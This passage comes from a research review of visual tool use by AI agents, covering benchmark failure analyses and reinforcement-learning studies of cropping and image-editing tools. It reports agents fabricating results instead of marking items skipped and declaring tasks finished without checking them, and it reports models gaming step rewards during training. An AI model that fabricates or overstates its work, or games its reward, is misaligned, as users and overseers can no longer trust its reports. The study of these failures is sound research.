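Stopping too early accounted for 18.0% of failures. In the table's example, GPT-5.5 wrote a report stating that the screenshots and a log were missing, then ended the run. Agents also fabricated results, although they were told not to and could mark an item as skipped. A judge given only the finished files passed 53.5% of GPT-5.5's runs, while one that also inspected the agent's actions passed 33.3%.

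Fabrication became a larger share of failures as models improved. In a wider comparison of 13 models, weak models more often produced nothing, while strong ones more often produced something that looked finished. This is a second way that better models' errors become harder to see.

Visual feedback could also mislead an agent that read the screen correctly. In one run, GPT-5.4 correctly edited a document's underlying file, then opened the document in a word processor. The window still showed an old version because the word processor had not reloaded the file. The model treated the edit as failed, repeated the procedure and replaced the correct file with an outdated one. In the break-even formula, false alarms like this one make correction harmful.

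### Why the benchmarks disagree

Newer models cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.4 was in both studies. The tasks differ in where the important information is. Ma and colleagues selected scenarios that a model could not complete without the images, so the model usually had to copy a name or number from a photograph straight into a tool call. On a desktop, much of the same information is also in files, logs and program output, which an agent can read as text without the risk of confusing two digits. The agent often needs screenshots to see what a program is displaying, but it gets most of the exact values from other sources.

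Some tests that look visual barely need vision. On OSWorld, an older benchmark of desktop tasks, Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 completed 79.1% of tasks using only the command line and 77.3% using only screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers*, found a similar result on OmniGAIA, a benchmark of questions about audio, images and video. GPT-5.4 scored 61.4% when it could view images and 64.4% when it had to rely on transcripts and text-reading software. But on LVOmniBench, which uses long videos, removing image access lowered its score from 58% to 41%. A benchmark's share of visual errors therefore depends heavily on how many of its answers can be found only in the images or video.

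Task length also matters. In WeaveBench, the agent works alone on one long task that requires several files, so it has many chances to stop too soon. In MM-ToolSandBox, the simulated user makes a new request after each round, which gets the model working again. An agent that stops early also makes fewer misreading errors, because it never reaches the later steps where it might have made them.

Finally, the two studies sort similar mistakes differently. In another WeaveBench run, Claude Opus 4.7 solved a puzzle game and then had to supply screenshots of the solved levels. It took them after the game had closed, so they did not show the levels. The model checked that the image files existed but did not open them to see whether the game was visible. Li and colleagues counted this as imprecise reasoning, a category that covers 16.9% of all failures, and kept the visual category for cases where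 the model looked at an image and misread it. In MM-ToolSandBox, a wrong result counts as a factual error whether the model misread the picture or never looked closely enough. Some WeaveBench failures that came from not looking are therefore counted under other headings, so the under-4% figure does not show that checking images was unimportant.

### Finishing without looking at the result

A third benchmark, *TOBench* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), has a separate category for this. It sets 100 tasks in customer service and creative work, with 324 tools. The best model, Qwen3.5-Plus, completed 41.0% of the tasks, while people completed 94.0%. No model completed more than two of the 13 hardest creative tasks.

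Liu and colleagues distinguish three ways a model can fail to check its work. It may not check at all. It may run a check that cannot reveal the fault, such as confirming that a file exists. Or it may inspect the parts but not the finished whole.

One run combined the last two. A hotel manager wanted a welcome slide for a boy called Leo, with a picture of him as an astronaut, a title, a greeting and the hotel's logo. The agent generated the picture, opened it and confirmed it looked right. It then placed the text and images on the slide by coordinates and saved the file. To check the result, it extracted the slide's text, listed its objects and confirmed that the file was in the folder. It decided that the presentation looked good and declared the task complete without ever rendering the slide. The elements overlapped and the formatting was wrong.

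The extracted text still included the template's placeholder, "Welcome Title", because the agent had put the real title in a new text box instead of replacing the placeholder. As in the text-based runs in the first section, the agent did not act on evidence of the error in the record. A rendered image would have made the fault much harder to miss, and the agent had a tool for producing one. Its instructions also required it to check the layout after finishing the slide, not just execute tool calls.

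Inspecting the output does not always help, though. In TOBench, perception errors became the main problem once a model could select and call the tools properly. Gemini 3 Pro opened a sketch of a wedding layout to prepare a budget, but counted 28 chairs instead of 27. At $5 a chair, this raised the spreadsheet's total from the correct $215 to $220. The formulas were correct, so inspecting the spreadsheet would not have revealed the mistake.

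In another task, Qwen 3.5 Plus had to place two signatures on the correct lines of a rental agreement. It kept adjusting their size and position from turn 5 to turn 40, but in the final version one signature covered a printed label and the other was far from its line. The model apparently could not judge the positions accurately enough to correct them.

Advice drawn from past runs may work better than a general instruction to check. Chen and colleagues had a separate agent read logs of earlier runs, identify recurring successes and failures, and write reusable instructions. These raised GPT-5.4's score on OmniGAIA from 61.4% to 76.7%, a larger gain than human-written instructions produced. But setting the model to its highest reasoning effort, with no added instructions, raised the score to 75.0%. GPT-5.4 also did at least as well on that benchmark without seeing the images, so the gains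 are little evidence that better instructions would help a model read a part number.

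## Models trained to use visual tools, and whether they use what the tools return

The agents in the last section learned about their tools from a prompt, and instructions to look carefully or check the result often made little difference. Developers can instead train a model to use tools, usually in two stages. First, in supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate solved examples. Then, in reinforcement learning, it makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever a scoring rule rewards. Training often raises accuracy, but higher accuracy does not show that a model uses what its tools return. When researchers replaced every returned crop with a random part of the picture, one trained model was as accurate as before, and another kept calling the crop tool until it reached its call limit.

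### What the examples and rewards teach

Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking with Programming Vision*, trained CodeVision, a family of models that write Python code to edit images. They wanted tasks that require a tool. Cropping, the usual choice, often adds only two to five points, and reinforcement learning without tools can match that gain. Rotated and mirrored images are much harder for models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 86.4% on a text-reading benchmark but 17.0% when the same images were flipped top to bottom.

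GPT-5 wrote about 5,000 examples for the supervised stage. The researchers altered each image in a known way, for instance by turning it upside down. They then ran GPT-5's code and compared the result with the original, which let them catch wrong rotations. Some examples need several tools or a series of smaller and smaller crops, and some need no tool. Each error-handling example includes a deliberate mistake, either a call to the wrong tool or a call that crashes, for instance because of a missing import. The example then shows how to read the error message, revise the code and try again.

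The reinforcement stage used about 40,000 questions. The reward for a whole attempt was

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + \beta_1 \sum_t R_{\text{strategy}}(a_t) - \beta_2 P$$

The first term rewards a correct answer in the right format, the second rewards useful steps $a_t$, and $P$ is a set of penalties. If a question requires $N$ tools, the model earns $1/N$ for each one it uses correctly. A crop earns more the better it overlaps the target region, but the model is rewarded only for improving on its best earlier crop. The model also tries each question eight times. If it rarely succeeds without an optional tool, such as a contrast adjustment, and does better with it, successful attempts that used the tool earn a bonus.

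The penalties exist because models learned to game the step rewards. In one run without penalties, the model correctly turned a sideways picture upright, then kept rotating it until its orientation was wrong again, and failed the question. The full system penalises making more than one call beyond the number required, changing the orientation of an upright picture, and reaching the right answer after a crop that missed the target.

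The table gives percentage accuracy for the 7B model and for versions that lack part of the training. V\* is a benchmark of questions about small details in large photographs. The two-tool benchmark, MVToolBench, contains questions about tiny text in pictures that the researchers rotated or flipped.

| Version | Text flipped top to bottom | V\* | Two-tool questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the base model | 17.0 | 74.6 | 18.1 |
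| Supervised examples only | 35.8 | 71.7 | 26.6 |
| Both stages, no step rewards | 61.5 | 78.5 | 50.7 |
| Both stages, no penalties | 66.3 | 71.2 | 55.9 |
| CodeVision-7B | 67.4 | 83.7 | 60.1 |

Reinforcement learning produced most of the gain, but it made no real progress without the supervised examples. The model needed some ability to write working tool calls before it could learn from its own attempts.

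CodeVision's large gains are on the rotations and flips used in its training. On V\*, where the pictures are upright and the useful tool is cropping, the gain shrinks as the base model improves. The 7B version gained 9.1 points over its base model, and the 32B version gained only 1.4.

In one of Guo and colleagues' examples of error recovery, the model mirrors a picture that needed a quarter turn, recognizes the mistake from the result, and rotates the picture instead. In another, its first crop cuts off part of the text, so it crops again. In a third, the crop lands just beside the target and the model fails. The first two examples show that a trained model can correct a silent error by looking at the returned image, but the examples don't show how often it does. Wu and colleagues did measure success rates for VDebugger's trained critic and refiner.

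### Tool access and training

Guo and colleagues do not say whether the base models could run code during testing, so some of the gain may come from having tools rather than from training. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-RFT++*, separated these two effects. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,200 questions about rotated, darkened, blurred or otherwise damaged images and tested it on 200 others. They scored answers by F1, which here measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer.

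Before training, the small model scored 32.1 when it answered directly and 37.8 when a prompt let it run Python. After training, it scored 50.7. Tool access therefore added 5.7 points and training another 12.9. GPT-4o, with no training for the task, rose from 34.4 to 59.0 when it could run Python. Training helped the small model much more than prompting did, but GPT-4o still scored higher with prompting alone.

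Most of the remaining mistakes did not raise errors, since code that rotates a picture by the wrong angle, for example, still runs. The trained 7B model produced code that ran in 98.5% of the steps where it was expected to write code. But only 86.3% of its programs performed the right kind of operation, and only 68.2% did for upside-down pictures.

### When training keeps or loses tool use

A model can also stop using its tools during training. In *ToolVision*, Mao, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B model with no reward for tool use, and its tool calls fell to zero while its total reward kept rising. Each call can go wrong through faulty code or a badly placed crop, so avoiding tools can be a safer way to earn the reward.

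Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, show that the outcome of reinforcement learning depends on the supervised examples that precede it. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B separately on three sets of 2,000 examples. Each example that used tools had one call in the first set, two or three in the second, and at least four in the third. All three models then received the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct final answers. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model used a tool, and its accuracy after both stages on five benchmarks of visual search, charts and mathematics.

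| Calls in the examples | Tool use before reinforcement | Tool use after | Accuracy with tools | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 67.7 | 75.0 | 67.7 | 67.7 |
| Two or three | 58.5 | 20.8 | 67.7 | 70.6 |
| Four or more | 50.6 | 5.4 | 66.2 | 68.9 |

Examples with the most calls led to the least tool use. Hu and colleagues explain this with an idealised model of training, in which an attempt becomes more likely if it earns more than the average reward. For one question, let $I$ be the share of attempts that use a tool, $C$ their accuracy, and $D$ the accuracy of attempts without one. Average accuracy is $A = IC + (1-I)D$, and the share of tool-using attempts changes at the rate

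$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I\,(C - A) = I\,(1-I)\,(C-D)$$

Tool use therefore grows only where it beats answering without tools. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on the examples with four or more tool calls scored 43.5% with tools available and 63.5% without, so it could earn more reward by not using them.

The model in the first row of the table used a tool on three quarters of the questions, but its accuracy was the same with and without tools, so frequent tool use after training is not evidence that the tools help.

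Examples from a stronger model can also teach a weaker model methods it can't carry out. When Mao and colleagues trained their model on examples from the much stronger Qwen3.6-plus, its accuracy on V\* fell from 77.5% to 59.7%. It had learned to crop by writing coordinates, as the stronger model did, but it couldn't see well enough to place them accurately. They then selected examples by checking after each step whether the tool's result helped a group of models, including small ones. Trained on these examples, the model scored 77.0% and often used an object detector to find the region to crop.

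### Replacing the crops

*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether models depend on what their tools return, using six open models and five benchmarks of fine visual detail. Four of them, DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner, Mini-o3 and Thyme, are versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that other researchers trained for visual tool use. The other two are the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B. All six models crop and enlarge parts of a picture, and Thyme does this by writing code.

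The audit interferes with the models in three ways:

1. It switches the tools off, which measures what tool access adds.
2. It replaces every crop the model requests with a random piece of the same picture, of the same shape. The model can react to what it gets, for example by asking again.
3. It replaces a single crop and measures how the model's preference among the answer options changes at that moment.

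The table shows the percentage accuracy of the first two on V\*. Each model could make at most 12 calls, and a run that ended without an answer counted as wrong. In the "forced answer" column, a model that reached the limit received a message that it had no calls left and had to answer.

| Model | Direct answering | Tools | Random crops | Random crops, forced answer | Calls per question, normal / random |
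|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | – | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | – | 0.1 / 0.1 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | – | 0.9 / 0.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 69.6 | 1.1 / 6.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 73.0 | 1.1 / 6.5 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 36.6 | 2.1 / 9.1 |

DeepEyes made about one call per question, and returning random crops changed its accuracy by no more than 1.6 points in either direction across the five benchmarks. In a variant of the test, Wang and colleagues returned coloured noise instead of a crop. When asked what a glove was made of, DeepEyes suggested rubber before its call, and after receiving the noise it wrote that the material did indeed look like rubber. This resembles the announced second looks in Shi and colleagues' experiment, except that DeepEyes actually requested another image.

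Thyme's scores also barely changed, but this was because it seldom received a random crop. It made about one call per ten questions on V\*, so the result is weak evidence of whether it ignores the crops. In the first comparison, some of Thyme's three-point gain with tools may come from the prompt, because switching the tools off also meant replacing each model's own instructions with a generic prompt.

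Pixel Reasoner fell between the extremes. Random crops lowered its scores by 2 to 4 points on four benchmarks and by 15.1 on the fifth, MME-RealWorld-Lite, where having tools had added 10.0. It seems to have used the crops where they were most useful.

### Noticing the problem without recovering

Mini-o3 and the two Qwen3-VL models did use the crops. They often detected that a crop did not show what they had requested, and requested another. In the glove question, Mini-o3 wrote that it seemed to have missed the glove, went back to the original picture and chose a new box, but the next crop was random too. Mini-o3 reached the limit of 12 calls in 84.8% of its runs on V\*, and Qwen3-VL-8B did so in 59.2%.

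The experiment made repair through the tool impossible, so $r$, as defined in the first section, was zero however often the model detected the fault. The sensible response was to abandon the tool and answer from the original picture, which was still available. Answering directly would have given each of these models more than 80% accuracy.

Forcing an answer at the call limit raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 30.4% to 73.0%, so most of its loss came from running out of calls. A developer could recover that part of the loss by adding one message at the limit. With a forced answer, Mini-o3 reached only 36.6%, less than half its accuracy without tools.

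Wang and colleagues take the remaining gap between forced answers and normal tool use as a sign that the models had lost useful visual evidence, though they allow that other reactions may contribute. Lost evidence can't fully explain the results, because the forced answers were also 11 to 46 points worse than direct ones. The wrong crops, or the text the models wrote about them, must also have done harm. Verma found a similar effect when a failed program stayed in the prompt, as did Fan and colleagues when descriptions of an old image stayed in the history.

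The Qwen3-VL models handled obvious tool failures better than plausible ones. When the tool returned a black rectangle instead of a random crop, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.8% and reached the call limit in only 26.2% of its runs. In one case, it attributed the black image to a technical problem and answered from the original picture. A random crop looks like a normal result, which seems to have led the model to keep calling the tool. Mini-o3 did even worse with black images, scoring 13.6%.

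Endless loops are rare when the tool works. Of 1,528 ordinary runs of Mini-o3 on V\*, 20 reached the limit. All 20 were wrong, and the model didn't use its last turn to give an answer in any of them. When the model used up all its calls, it also tended to jump to an unrelated part of the picture instead of refining its last crop.

### Measuring what one crop contributes

The second test mixes the effect of a bad crop with everything the model does afterwards. The third isolates one crop. Wang and colleagues stop the model just before a call, append the marker that opens its answer, and read the probability it gives to each option. They do the same just after the crop arrives. The probability gap is

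$$g = P(\text{correct option}) - P(\text{strongest wrong option})$$

which runs from −1 to 1. They measure it before call $i$, after the real crop, and after a random crop in its place. Visual Evidence Gain, or VEG, is the change with the real crop minus the change with the random one:

$$\text{VEG}_i = (g_i^{\text{real}} - g_{i-1}) - (g_i^{\text{random}} - g_{i-1}) = g_i^{\text{real}} - g_i^{\text{random}}$$

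Suppose that before a tool call, a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.50 and the strongest wrong one 0.30, so the gap is 0.20. After the real crop, the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.10, a gap of 0.70. After a random crop, they are 0.55 and 0.25, a gap of 0.30. The real crop widened the gap by 0.50 and the random one by 0.10, so the VEG is the difference, 0.40.

The subtraction matters because an irrelevant crop can also move a model towards the right answer. For DeepEyes on V\*, the gap widened by an average of 0.412 after a real crop and 0.359 after a random one, giving a mean VEG of 0.053. About 87% of the apparent benefit of a call therefore did not depend on what the crop showed. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the averages were 0.200 and 0.001, so nearly all of the benefit came from the content of the real crop.

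| Model | Mean VEG | Calls with almost no effect (%) | Calls made when already near-certain (%) | Mean VEG of the other calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.053 | 81 | 37 | 0.10 |
| Mini-o3 | 0.063 | 29 | 21 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.198 | 56 | 64 | 0.55 |

"Almost no effect" means a VEG between −0.01 and 0.01. "Near-certain" means the gap in favour of the correct option was already above 0.95 before the call, so the crop could add almost nothing. Qwen3-VL-8B was near-certain when it made most of its calls, but its crops had a large effect on the rest. In runs that ended with a wrong answer, its crops moved it away from the correct option by 0.20 on average.

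Mini-o3's crops became less useful as a run went on. Mean VEG fell from 0.104 for the first crop to 0.070 for the second, 0.032 for the third and 0.011 for later ones, while the share of crops that did harm rose from 11% to 21%. Questions that need many crops are probably harder to begin with, which may explain part of the decline.

### Unneeded calls and ignored calls

Wang and colleagues use these measurements to sort runs into four groups. The first group contains runs with no call. In "calling without looking", the model was near-certain of the correct option before its first call, or none of its crops raised support for that option. In "looking without planning", at least one crop helped, but the model kept calling after it had become near-certain, or used up its calls. The remaining runs are "calibrated". The table gives the share of runs in each group on V\*, the gain over direct answering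 in percentage points, and how much of that gain came from calibrated runs.

| Model | No call (%) | Without looking (%) | Without planning (%) | Calibrated (%) | Total gain | From calibrated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1 | 58.6 | 4.2 | 24.1 | +4.4 | +3.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2 | 70.7 | 3.1 | 20.9 | +6.9 | +7.6 |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5 | 34.6 | 9.9 | 45.0 | +5.5 | +3.3 |

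For Qwen3-VL-8B, about a fifth of the runs accounted for the whole gain, and the other groups together lost a little. The gain was much less concentrated for Mini-o3, where 45% of the runs accounted for 60% of it. On HR-Bench-4K, another benchmark of large photographs, calibrated runs again contributed most of the gain for both models.

Some of this concentration follows from how the groups are defined. VEG measures movement towards the correct answer, so a run counts as calibrated only if a crop made the correct answer more likely. If the model was already nearly certain of the correct answer, a crop could hardly make it more likely. One would therefore expect the calibrated group to account for most of the improvement.

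The name "calling without looking" also covers two different behaviours. DeepEyes and Qwen3-VL-8B have almost the same share of runs in this group, but random crops did not lower DeepEyes's accuracy and cut Qwen3-VL-8B's by 60.7 points. Qwen3-VL-8B mostly made calls it did not need, because the right answer was already its most likely one, but wrong crops strongly affected its answers. Only DeepEyes seems to have generally ignored its crops. Unneeded calls take time but do little harm if the tool works. Ignoring what a tool returns is a problem for self-correction, because the model can't use the result to detect a mistake.

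An independent check supports the grouping. Across DeepEyes, Mini-o3 and Qwen3-VL-8B, the model had written its final answer before the first tool call in about 58% of the runs classed as "without looking" and about 28% of the calibrated runs.

The audit covers only cropping, and models may treat results from other tools, such as text readers, detectors and code, differently. The audit also covers only open models with at most 8 billion parameters, because measuring VEG requires the model's probabilities, which companies such as OpenAI do not provide. It is therefore unknown whether the strongest commercial models ignore their crops.

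### Rewarding answers and rewarding steps

Wang and colleagues suspect that the cause is reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. This training gives the same reward whether the model reads the answer from a crop or ignores the crop and guesses correctly. It also doesn't penalize redundant calls on the way to a right answer. They present this as a hypothesis, since testing it would require training the same model several times with only the reward changed.

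Their own results fit it only partly. DeepEyes, the clearest case of ignored crops, was trained with a reward that also encouraged tool calls, according to *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Sahin and colleagues, 2026). When Dong and colleagues added a similar bonus to their own training, their model often answered before calling a tool, presumably because a call made after the answer still earned the bonus. Mini-o3 started from the same base model as DeepEyes but reacted strongly to its own crops, so something other than the base model made the difference.

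Dong and colleagues also compared rewarding individual steps with rewarding only the answer. Their step rewards measure whether a crop covers the target, whether a rotation leaves the picture upright, and whether a line or point on a chart is in the right place. The table gives the scores of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on four of their 11 benchmarks.

| Reward | Rotated or flipped documents | VisualProbe (small details) | ChartQA-Pro | TableVQA |
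|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 50.2 | 28.4 | 31.7 | 66.2 |
| Answers only | 62.6 | 41.9 | 37.6 | 70.6 |
| Answers and a bonus for tool use | 71.1 | 44.1 | 35.2 | 68.3 |
| Answers and steps together | 58.1 | 41.4 | 35.9 | 70.5 |
| Steps first, then answers only | 77.3 | 46.5 | 38.8 | 70.2 |

Adding the step rewards to the answer reward lowered scores on nine of the 11 benchmarks, and the model tended to fall back on reasoning in text. Training with the step rewards first and the answer reward afterwards beat training with the answer reward alone on eight benchmarks. In the second stage, the model generally called tools increasingly often, although only the answer was rewarded. This agrees with Hu and colleagues' formula. Once a model can use its tools well, an answer-only reward reinforces their use.

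The other evidence is similarly mixed. In CodeVision, removing the step rewards lowered accuracy by 9.4 points on the two-tool questions and 5.2 on V\*. Liu and colleagues raised F1 from 35.6 to 50.7 by rewarding any block of code, whatever it did. But they scored each response separately, so without that reward a coding step earned nothing for leading to a right answer. Their comparison is therefore a poor test of ordinary answer-only training. Rewarding code for resembling a reference program lowered F1 to 28.4, below the untrained model's 32.1.

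A reward for tool use works better if it is limited to questions where tools help. Before reinforcement learning, Mao and colleagues had their model try each question 16 times without tools. If it was right at most half the time, it made eight more attempts with tools available. During training, they gave a bonus for successful tool use only on questions where tools had helped in these attempts. The model scored 85.9% on V\*, compared with 77.0% for one that received the same bonus on every question. The uniform bonus also led to more pointless operations, such as redisplaying the unchanged image.

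These experiments mostly measure accuracy, which can rise even if the model makes little use of the returned images. Rewards for well-placed crops don't measure that use either, since a model can crop the right region and still answer without using it.

Hu and colleagues come closest to measuring how models use tool results. From their set of examples with four or more calls each, they kept 16%, selected mainly for having the most reasoning before each call, and repeated these to keep the amount of training about equal. They then applied the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only the answer. Accuracy rose from 66.2% to 69.8%, and access to tools now raised accuracy by 1.2 points instead of lowering it by 2.7. A random selection matched for data source, tool type and length reached 68.4%, so more than half of the gain came from features of the chosen examples other than the amount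 of reasoning before each call.

They then had GPT-6.1-Sol, an OpenAI model, judge a sample of runs on two sets of mathematics problems with images. When code ran successfully, the original model used its output correctly 41.9% of the time on one set and 58.5% on the other, compared with 71.3% and 84.2% for the model trained on the selected examples. These figures concern the use of calculation results rather than crops, and the judge may have made mistakes. But the reward was the same in both cases, so an answer-only reward does not by itself prevent a model from learning to use what its tools return.
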